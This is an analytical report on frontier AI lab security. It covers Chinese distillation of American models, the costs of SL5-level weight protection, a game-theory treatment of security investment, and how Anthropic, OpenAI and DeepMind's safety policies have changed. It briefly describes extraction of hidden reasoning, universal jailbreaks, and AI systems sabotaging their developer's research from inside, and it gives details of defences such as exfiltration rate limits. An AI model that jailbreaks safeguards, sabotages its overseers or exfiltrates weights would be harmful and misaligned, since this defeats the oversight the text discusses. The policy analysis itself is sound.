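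This matters because the agencies suggest that labs limit the depth of a model's reasoning for suspected copiers, vary the answers, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling its owner. These methods spoil the copier's training data, but they also mean that an honest customer under suspicion could be cheated by paying for the best model and secretly getting a worse one. The agencies do say that labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. A lab can also add small random errors to its answers, which makes copying harder but can make the model less accurate for everyone.

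When a lab hides a model's chain of thought, customers can no longer read the reasoning to see where an answer went wrong. The reasoning is also difficult to hide. In early July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks then stopped working.

A lab doesn't control all the places where it sells its model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share the customer's prompts with Anthropic. Businesses value that promise, but it can prevent Anthropic from noticing distillation. Amazon also has less to lose from distillation than Anthropic does, because it offers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot too. CNAS observes that a cloud provider can do well whichever developer is ahead.

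Anthropic has already given up some revenue by not selling commercial access to Claude in China, a policy it attributes to national security. Demand is clear from CNAS's finding that the leading unauthorised reseller of access to Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. But these buyers' ordinary questions pass through the same resellers that distillers use, which makes the copying harder to spot.

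### Why rival labs share what they find

American labs compete for researchers and sue each other, but they cooperate against distillation. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators of distillation to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and it used other companies' observations to make some of its attributions. OpenAI gave its findings about the July campaign to the government and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs.

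Labs have practical reasons to share evidence of copying with each other. A copier can spread its requests across several labs and cloud services, so none of them sees enough to recognise the pattern. A list of suspicious network addresses is much more useful to a lab when it can compare the list with a competitor's. Sharing the list also reveals very little, since it contains no weights or training methods.

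American labs also share a commercial interest in preventing Chinese companies from copying their models. If Moonshot distils Claude and sells the result cheaply, both Anthropic and OpenAI may lose customers, so OpenAI benefits from helping to protect a direct competitor's model. CNAS adds that Chinese developers can freely distil from one another once one of them has copied an American model, so the American industry is only as well protected as its most easily copied leading model. By contrast, a lab that catches a departing researcher with another lab's documents has no comparable reason to warn the other lab.

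Cooperation still has limits. A lab might prefer that distillers copy a competitor's model instead of its own, and each lab can hope that the others will do the expensive investigations. In June 2026 CNAS noted that xAI wasn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the forum's members lacked whatever evidence of copying xAI had. CNAS also reports that companies hesitate to share information because they aren't sure how antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' records, apply.

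### How much the copying matters

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has improved their models. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. No outside analyst has the model or the data, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models seem closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding ability is easier to distil, or because Chinese developers concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

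CNAS nevertheless thinks distillation makes a large difference. It cites Chinese researchers who have talked about the industry's reliance on it, and limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved a model on particular tests. It also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they got nothing from these campaigns. That is a persuasive reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that it helps a lot. If 16 million exchanges cost $20 million or less, they could be worth buying even if they contributed only a little to a model that cost far more to develop.

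The token figures also need care. CNAS says that even if the tokens taken from Claude were split among three companies, each share would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on good examples. Splitting Lambert's estimate equally would give each company 8 to 21 times that amount. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so at the same number of tokens per exchange it would have collected about 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1. The 12 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July 2026 would come to far more, although some may have served mainly to answer DeepSeek's customers.

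Sceptics also point to what the labs stand to gain. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House a letter describing DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, OpenAI proposed that a group of allied countries ban Chinese-made models that violate users' privacy or create security risks, including the risk of intellectual property theft. Such a ban would protect users from those risks but also remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors. Anthropic has supported export controls on advanced chips for years, and it cites distillation in their defence. It argues that people see China's rapid progress as proof that the controls have failed only because they don't realise how much of it came from American models. The argument may be right, but Anthropic benefits commercially if the government accepts it.

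Stout argues that banning open-weight models would give a few American companies a legally protected market. He thinks the owner of the interface is best placed to stop industrial-scale copying, since it can see the accounts, payments and questions long before a regulator can. If the government shields labs from foreign competitors, they have less reason to fix their own security. The labs are also accused of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, a charge that Just Security's article discusses.

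The article still favours sanctions. It argues that companies that copy American models currently face almost no consequences, and that technical defences can't change this when those companies can replace a banned account within hours. Distillation also harms people other than the labs, because copied models may lose the original's safeguards and the Chinese military has bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. These harms would justify some government action even if every lab defended its revenue perfectly.

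Alibaba's campaign gives some support to both sides. Anthropic publicly accused the company in June 2026, but the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba continued into July. This may mean that Anthropic could have done more to keep out a known copier, or that a determined copier can continue for weeks after being caught.

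## What strong security costs, and how competition adds to the cost

Keeping a foreign intelligence service away from a model's weights costs a lab far more than closing suspicious accounts. The lab has to pay for more security staff, special buildings and different hardware. It may also do research more slowly and release models later. These delays don't appear in any budget, but they may matter more than the spending because they let competitors get ahead.

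### The published figures

No lab has published an audited figure for the cost of SL5 or any lower security level. The available figures are guesses, expectations, targets and poll results from a handful of sources.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and runs the non-profit Palisade Research, offered a guess in a February 2024 talk. Before a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated how many staff the company expected to need for ASL-3, its own security standard for more dangerous models. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) contains polls of people at AI security workshops and Dean's own forecasts. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets a target date on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with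 labs, data centre companies and government specialists.

| Figure | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of a lab's total budget for SL5 | Ladish, February 2024 | A personal guess, which he called not very well calibrated |
| Up to five years for some of the research SL5 needs | RAND, as reported by Ladish in February 2024 | An interim version of RAND's report on weights |
| 5–10% of employees for ASL-3 security | Anthropic, before February 2026 | The company's expectation, not a headcount |
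| 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 | Dean, April 2025 | A scenario in which the government makes it a top priority |
| Six months or more for SL5, even with over $100 billion | Poll in Dean, November 2024 | The view of 15 out of 27 workshop participants |
| SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 | Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | A target |

A tenth of a frontier lab's employees can cost much less than a tenth of its budget, because computing power takes up much of the budget. If pay were a fifth of the budget, for example, 5–10% of employees on average salaries would account for only 1–2% of it. Equipment would add to that, but the total would probably still be far below a third of the budget.

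ASL-3 was also meant to stop weaker attackers than SL5. Anthropic designed it to stop corporate espionage teams, criminals and ordinary employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company or employees with access to the systems that process the weights. So the cheaper standard covered a commercial rival's spies but not a determined foreign state. Anthropic said it excluded these groups because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. It did not give cost as a reason.

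Ladish's guess may be too high for today's labs, because their budgets have grown since 2024 and some security costs, such as designing a secure system, don't grow in proportion. If half of the security cost were fixed and half grew with the budget, a lab that tripled its budget would see security's share of it fall from 33% to 22%. But the original guess could equally have been too low.

### Staff

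When Ladish worked at Anthropic in 2022, its security team was two people working part-time. He said it had grown to a few dozen people by early 2024 and would soon double. People who can defend against states are scarce, and labs have to compete with other technology companies to hire them.

SL5 would also take up the time of staff who aren't on the security team. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of clearance. Only people with the highest level could enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. They would also have to escort everyone else, including technicians replacing a part. The lab would recheck its most trusted staff every 13 months, starting with a long questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

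Governments have some security powers that a private company can't buy. Ladish notes that hiring laws limit how closely a company can screen applicants, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They also question how much a company can monitor employees under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Employees with the highest clearance would face restrictions after leaving, and California's ban on non-competes could make some of these unenforceable.

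### Buildings and chips

The SL5 Task Force's draft describes a network with no internet connection. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Only code that the lab has already tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers can't experiment interactively inside the enclave.

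The rooms resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence. They have interlocking doors, shielding against radio signals, and normally no windows. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding because a state could otherwise reconstruct information from the electromagnetic signals computers give off.

The chips have to change too. An AI chip normally relies on a host computer, so someone who controls the host may be able to read the model. Under the draft standard, data would stay encrypted until it was inside the AI chip, and the chip would block the host's access. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers' commercial security plans don't cover physical attacks.

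The manufacturer has to include these features before tapeout, when it sends the finished chip design for production, and a lab that wants to influence the design has to start negotiating years earlier. Buildings also need early planning, because it is hard to shield a data centre that is already full of computers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on work with long lead times. They want labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

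This is consistent with the workshop poll, in which most participants doubted that even $100 billion would be enough to reach SL5 in six months, because the poll didn't assume that a lab had spent years preparing. But money spent on preparation is wasted if the lab never needs SL5, and a lab may value being ready much less than its country does. Suppose that preparing costs the invented lab from the Gordon–Loeb example $1 billion, that it has a one in four chance of needing SL5, and that being ready would then prevent a theft. Preparation is worth up to $12.5 billion to the public but only $125 million to the lab.

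Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Their help suggests that the labs take the problem seriously. But helping with a draft costs much less than ordering the buildings, and the draft doesn't commit any lab to order them.

### Slower research and later releases

According to RAND, a lab must give up significantly more productivity and convenience at SL4 and above than at lower levels. SL4 includes putting leak prevention ahead of the lab's other goals. At SL5, staff couldn't plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

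Under strong security, researchers would need to wait for permission to run some experiments and to use new software. They would also discuss their work with fewer people, because the main protection Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic insights is to divide them into compartments. Safety research could suffer more than most work, because much of it involves running varied tests on the newest model, and giving more people that access makes the model easier to steal. Researchers who dislike these conditions can move to a competitor.

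Strong security might make training across several sites impractical. Thiergart and colleagues would require labs to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical drives, and suggest that a lab might synchronise training this way once a day. They admit that this could rule out some kinds of training. The lab would also have to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for attacks, although nobody yet has a reliable way to detect the most sophisticated attacks.

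Nobody has measured how much strong security would slow a lab down. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that seemed likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could reduce the conflict between security and productivity by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

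A lab may also have to delay a release until its security is ready. Under the older policy, Anthropic would restrict the release and further scaling of a model if it couldn't show that the required safeguards were in place. A lab can avoid some of the delay by preparing early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these protections when its latest model didn't yet need them, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under the standard.

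SL5 poses a bigger problem for sales, because a model on an isolated network can't answer customers over the internet. RAND said in 2024 that labs needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5. The Task Force designed its standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research and makes more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A lab that still depends on sales would have to withhold its best model from customers or keep another copy on less secure servers, where a state could steal it.

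### Limiting how fast data can leave

Some protection is much cheaper than a new building. Weights are large files, so a lab can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data can leave the data centre. Dean broadly describes this as the main challenge in reaching SL3 for weights. He gives no price, but a lab can cap a network connection without waiting for new chips.

Dean forecasts that a frontier model's weights will take up 8 terabytes in December 2026, and he counts a lab as secure if an attacker would need more than two months to steal them. Sending 8 terabytes in 60 days requires about 1.5 megabytes per second, so the lab would have to keep outgoing traffic below that. At roughly four bytes per token, this limit allows about 33 billion tokens of text a day, which is probably enough for research but might not be for a popular commercial service, especially one that produces images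 or video.

The limit has to apply to the combined transfers from all the sites that hold the weights. If five sites each allowed 1.5 megabytes per second, an attacker who had broken into all of them could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 12 days.

RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits at SL4, one level later than Dean does. Thiergart and colleagues also require a physical limit as a last defence, but don't set an exact threshold. They note that such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send.

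Limiting how much data can leave a lab does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, which can be small enough for an employee to memorize. Dean estimates that stealing a month's most valuable secrets could require removing only 1 kilobyte, compared with 2 terabytes a month for weights. He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures work out to two billion.

### How much security a lab will buy for itself

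Ladish thinks labs' own incentives to protect their models are enough to get them to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. He thinks SL5 costs so much that a company would fall behind if it paid for it and its competitors didn't. In early 2024 he guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

By his own estimate, security could take a third of a lab's budget. A competitor with the same budget and no such expense would then have 1.5 times as much for everything else. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate RAND cites, the secure lab would need between four and five months of progress to make up for having a third less computing power. The security measures would also slow its research, adding to the delay.

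Many specialists seem to agree with him about SL5. In the November 2024 poll in Dean, 17 of the 27 participants thought no AI company would successfully adopt SL5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or a strong incentive, while five disagreed. The group was small, and people who attend an AI security workshop may be more worried than most.

Dean is more optimistic about SL3. He expected that American labs would have little reason to improve security in 2025 but would reach SL3 in 2026, once their models could speed up AI research enough for a lead to compound. He may have been too pessimistic about 2025, when OpenAI tightened its internal controls and Anthropic activated ASL-3. Neither event shows that a lab would pay for SL5 on its own.

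### A game between two labs

A hypothetical game shows how competition can keep two labs from buying security that would benefit them both. Each lab decides whether to build defences that can stop a foreign state, and the state will steal from whichever lab has weaker defences. Ladish gives the real example of Chinese hackers who obtained designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others.

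Each cell of the table gives Lab A's payoff and then Lab B's.

| | B secures | B doesn't secure |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **A doesn't secure** | 9, 3 | 7, 7 |

These payoffs could arise as follows. Each lab starts with 10, and security costs 2. If the state steals a model from either lab, both labs lose 3, because the state gives the model to a company that competes with them. If only one lab secures its model, it also loses 2 in business to the other, which can work faster. The secure lab ends up with 10 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 3, and the other with 10 − 3 + 2 = 9.

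If B secures, A gets 8 by securing and 9 by not securing. If B doesn't secure, A gets 3 by securing and 7 by not securing. So A does better without security whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Neither secures, and each gets 7, although each would have got 8 if both had secured. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Defence against a domestic rival is different because the lab that pays for it keeps the benefit. Suppose theft by a rival again causes a loss of 3, but only to the lab that is robbed. Suppose also that a lab can prevent the theft by spending 1, without slowing its research. The lab then gets 9 (10 − 1) with security and 7 (10 − 3) without it, whatever other labs do, so it has no reason to wait for them.

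A penalty on weak security could change the outcome of the first game. If the penalty is above 1 and B secures, A will secure too, because not securing would give it less than the 8 it gets from securing. Joint security is then stable. But if the penalty is below 4, mutual weakness is also stable, because a lab that secures alone gets only 3. With a penalty of 2, A should secure only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to. If the penalty is above 4, each lab does best by securing, whatever the other does.

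With more labs, it is harder to be confident that all of them will secure their models. If each of six labs independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is about 53%.

### Where the game could mislead

The game leaves out the customers that strong security can attract. Government agencies and large companies may prefer a lab they trust with sensitive work. If only one lab is secure and it wins business worth b from the other, its payoff rises to 3 + b and the other's falls to 9 − b. This has the same effect as a penalty. Joint security becomes stable when b is above 1, and each lab secures its models regardless of what the other does when b is above 4.

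But customers can't easily judge a lab's defences, and they want a model they can use over the internet, which SL5 makes difficult. The prospect of their business may therefore give labs good reason to reach SL3 or SL4 but little reason to go further, which fits Ladish's view of where labs will stop.

A lab with a large lead also has more to lose. In the game, the state gains as much from stealing either lab's model, but if A is a year ahead, B's model is a poor substitute for A's. Suppose a theft from A lowers A's payoff by 6, while a theft from B lowers it by only 1. If B doesn't secure its model, A gets 10 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 5 by securing and 4 by not securing. If B does, A gets 8 by securing and 6 by not securing. A is now better off securing its model whether or not B does.

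This is probably the best reason to doubt that competition always leads to weak security, and it resembles Dean's point about compounding leads. The argument is weaker when the leading labs are close together, or when staff carry ideas between them so quickly that no lead lasts. It also doesn't change B's incentive, since B still gains from keeping its security weak if it loses 3 from a theft.

Labs that deal with each other for years might cooperate without a penalty, because each could threaten to abandon its own security if the other did. A lab that cheated would get 9 instead of 8 in the first round, but 7 instead of 8 in each later round. The threat should work if each lab values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But labs can't easily see each other's defences, and a lab that has already paid for a secure building has little reason to abandon it as a punishment.

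The payoffs leave out the harm to everyone else, so the public has more to gain from joint security than the extra point for each lab suggests.

### Whether better security encourages racing

Better security could speed up the race between countries, offsetting some of its benefits. If a rival country can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less because the lead won't last, and losing is less serious because the loser can soon catch up. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have a stronger reason to hurry.

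A simple contest shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two countries compete for a lead worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each does best by spending 25. If the loser has a 60% chance of stealing the winner's model and wiping out the lead, winning is worth only 40 on average, and each country spends 10. Perfect security would therefore make both countries spend two and a half times as much on the race. The same reasoning applies to two labs in one country that learn to keep secrets from each other.

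The contest leaves out what the thief does with the stolen model. Ladish argues that a government or group willing to steal a powerful model may also be less careful with it and may rush to make it more powerful. A thief could also cheaply remove the model's safeguards, as Ladish's group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. In Dean's scenario, China's theft of an American model narrows the gap and intensifies the race, and both countries increasingly sabotage each other's projects. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows how weak security could also lead to more racing.

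Strong security also slows down the lab that adopts it, at least at first. But a protected lead gives the lab time for testing. A lab that is six months ahead can spend three months checking whether a model is safe and still be ahead. It can't count on having that time if a competitor might steal the model tomorrow.

Strong security probably raises the value of winning the AI race. Whether it speeds up the race overall depends on how much it slows research and whether the leader uses its lead to be careful. A lab safe from foreign theft could still feel unable to slow down because of a domestic competitor.

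## What labs have promised and what they have done

Labs have written their fear of falling behind a competitor into their security promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that describes how dangerous their models could become and how the company intends to protect them as that danger grows. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

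These policies cover catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a stolen model to make a biological weapon, not lost sales. A lab can protect its secrets from competitors without promising the public anything, so a policy that doesn't mention competitors doesn't show that the lab ignores them.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, saying they weren't yet capable of the harms the policy covered. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude and published detailed counts of their requests. Anthropic had evidently kept watching for distillation even though no safety policy required it to.

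### What three labs currently promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties security most closely to RAND's scale. It recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. For a model that could help cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

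OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it complies with Californian and European rules. Both documents list types of protection, such as encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access, screening staff and restricting what a running model can send out. Neither commits OpenAI to a RAND level.

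Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in July 2026. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries named | Opportunistic thieves, well-resourced groups, top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive, mostly in its recommendations for the industry | "External and internal adversaries" | Insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments; states as possible thieves of cyber models |
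| Adversaries excluded | Under ASL-3, state programmes that target the company, and sophisticated insiders | None named | None outright, but SL2+ isn't designed to stop states |
| Level promised | At least ASL-3, plus research on stopping states; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | No level, only a list of protections | SL2+ to SL4 recommended, depending on the model |
| Dependence on competitors | Promises to delay models only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are well protected | May lower safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | May accept the security that others give to similar models |
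| Domestic rivals as thieves | By implication only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the three promises SL5.

Anthropic's recommendations for models that can automate AI research refer to rivals implicitly. Anthropic thinks a developer should defend such a model against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. Developers within the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", which implies that a developer outside it might be a threat, whatever country it is in.

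That distinction makes little commercial sense, because a competitor could obey every safety rule and still want Anthropic's training methods. The exemption makes sense only if the security is meant to keep a powerful model away from people who would use it recklessly, and a well-regulated competitor is unlikely to do that.

### How DeepMind weighs theft by states

Google DeepMind is unusually open about the trade-off between security and speed. It recommends only SL2+ security for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, though it accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft and that society could adapt, so higher security "and the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not justified.

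This is close to the reasoning in the Gordon–Loeb model, since DeepMind has judged that the next unit of security would cost more than the harm it prevented. DeepMind considers harm to society as well as to Google. But much of the loss from slower innovation would fall on Google, while most of the harm from a foreign state's cyberattacks would fall on others. That gives DeepMind a reason to be optimistic about how well society would adapt.

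DeepMind justifies SL2+ differently for models that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It argues that the groups that would gain the most from such a model have limited or moderate resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is persuasive if the group that steals the model is also the one that uses it, but less so if a capable thief sells the weights or posts them online, where a much weaker group could download them.

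DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed these recommendations. The extra measures in SL2+ can include tests that simulate advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient hackers who often work for states. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the higher level but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

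### What the competitor clauses allow

Google DeepMind argues that some protections help society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and a foreign state has an independent 90% chance of stealing each. The state then has a 99% chance of getting at least one. If one lab improves its security enough to cut the chance of theft to 30%, the state still has a 93% chance of getting at least one model. If both labs do so, that chance falls to 51%.

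This is a good argument for every lab to improve its security, but it also gives each lab an excuse to wait. DeepMind can approve a model that doesn't meet the recommended security level if it judges the protections adequate, for example because they match or exceed what other developers apply to similar models. It can also approve one if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. DeepMind's highest recommendation is SL4, which it stresses "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take on.

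OpenAI's clause is stricter. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

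The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitor, but the difference may be small. If protection were measured from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a competitor at 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3 if it met the other conditions. DeepMind's wording might allow a drop all the way to 3. In both cases, the least careful lab with a comparable model can lower the standard that more careful labs apply.

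Labs would find it harder to invoke these clauses over a competitor's weak protection against theft than over its weak protection against misuse. An outsider can test whether a competitor's public model will explain how to make a weapon, but can't inspect the servers that hold its weights. OpenAI would therefore struggle to confirm rigorously that a competitor was guarding its weights badly. DeepMind requires only its own assessment, so it might be able to act on weaker evidence.

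These clauses mention competitors because a competitor's weak security could make a lab's own security expensive or pointless, not because competitors might steal anything. A domestic competitor can therefore give a lab a reason to spend less on stopping foreign states. The commercial motive doesn't weaken in the same way, because a lab that wants to keep its customers still has to keep its secrets from rivals, even if other labs are careless.

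### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the insider exception

Anthropic's record shows how a lab can change a promise as the time to keep it approaches. Anthropic built its original 2023 policy on commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

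Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The new version made ASL-3 easier to meet by reducing the range of insiders Anthropic had to guard against. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

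The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one, but the public record doesn't establish this. A company might also realize that a requirement is unnecessary only when it has to apply it.

The standard was partly meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that this danger depends on large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past those safeguards, more likely to cause that than a theft. It added that employees didn't change the risk much because few of them would be capable of stealing the model.

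The other capability that required ASL-3 was speeding up AI research. Anthropic said the main danger with models that can do this was that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from inside. Stopping employees from stealing the weights would do little to prevent such sabotage.

The argument about weapons is weaker than the one about sabotage. A single thief can give many people an unguarded model by posting its weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Jailbreaks may still have been the more likely danger, but Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds one, whereas it can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

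The number of employees capable of theft may also be a poor guide to the risk, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can do much of what that employee can. Suppose 300 people can access systems that process the weights, and in any given year a state has a 0.1% chance of compromising each of them. If these chances are independent, the state has a 26% chance of compromising at least one person that year. These figures are invented, but they show why an exception for insiders also makes it easier for outsiders to steal the model.

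The exception matters most for defence against foreign states. The threat of prosecution helps to deter a domestic rival from bribing an Anthropic employee, but intelligence services routinely recruit insiders. Anthropic had already excluded states' targeted programmes from the threats ASL-3 covers, so the change widened an existing gap in its defences against them.

### What version 3 changed

Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned a later standard, ASL-4, to protect the weights against theft by states once its models could dramatically accelerate AI development. It hadn't yet defined the details. Anthropic also had a competitor clause, which allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

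Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced the planned ASL-4 standard with two sets of goals. The first covers Anthropic's own plans. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and if its models can automate AI research, it will complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects to look for unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees.

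The second set contains recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a top-tier state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require "security roughly in line with RAND SL4".

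SL4 security may not be enough to protect a model that can automate AI research. It is meant to stop states' routine operations, and a state would have good reason to make stealing such a model a top priority. Anthropic considers a model capable of this if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress.

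#### The case for and against the change

Anthropic says it changed its approach because of a collective action problem. If it stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It has also cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against the strongest states isn't currently possible and will need help from national security agencies. If RAND is right, Anthropic couldn't have kept a promise to achieve that protection on its own.

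The older promise would have been easier to judge, though, because it required Anthropic to protect its weights against states by the time its models reached the threshold. Anthropic can now keep its promise by completing its research projects, even if it remains vulnerable to states.

Anthropic has put some pressure on itself. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with security goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. It says it will openly grade itself against them and try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. In the policy, it admits that such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This suggests that Anthropic's managers expect some internal decisions to go against security without outside pressure.

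#### Promises that depend on a lead

Anthropic still makes firmer promises about two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
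- **Competitors are well protected.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection. It will delay its own models if necessary.

Both promises make sense in the two-lab game. The first applies when Anthropic's lead is large enough to make security worthwhile whatever the other lab does. The second resembles an offer to secure its models if the other lab does the same, which could work if both labs made the offer and could check each other's defences.

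But Anthropic promises least when several labs are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and its second promise doesn't apply because of the careless lab. A state would also find it easiest to steal a model in that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to it.

### How secure the labs really are

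No lab publicly claims to have reached a particular RAND security level across the company. The available estimates, starting with Ladish's from early 2024, are informed guesses by people who talk to the labs or read their documents.

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between just finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She thought some very advanced labs might be starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which limits on how fast data can leave a data centre do not protect.

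*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates frontier companies' security as roughly equivalent to SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, which stops computers from running any program that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit through the network, while SL4 would require enforcing it through hardware.

If these guesses are comparable, the typical lab has gained less than a full level in the two years since Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. They may not be comparable, because RAND's levels describe a whole system and a lab can be strong in one area and weak in another. The three sources may also rely on similar conversations and documents, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

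They do fit Ladish's view that labs' own incentives are enough to get them to SL3 but not to SL5. The same pattern could also arise because each level is harder to reach than the last, and labs need time to build better defences even if they want them.

Recent mistakes suggest that some labs may have weaknesses that a RAND level hides. The 2026 essay lists three at Anthropic:

- In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured the system that manages its web content, and details of its unreleased Mythos Preview model became public.
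- Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
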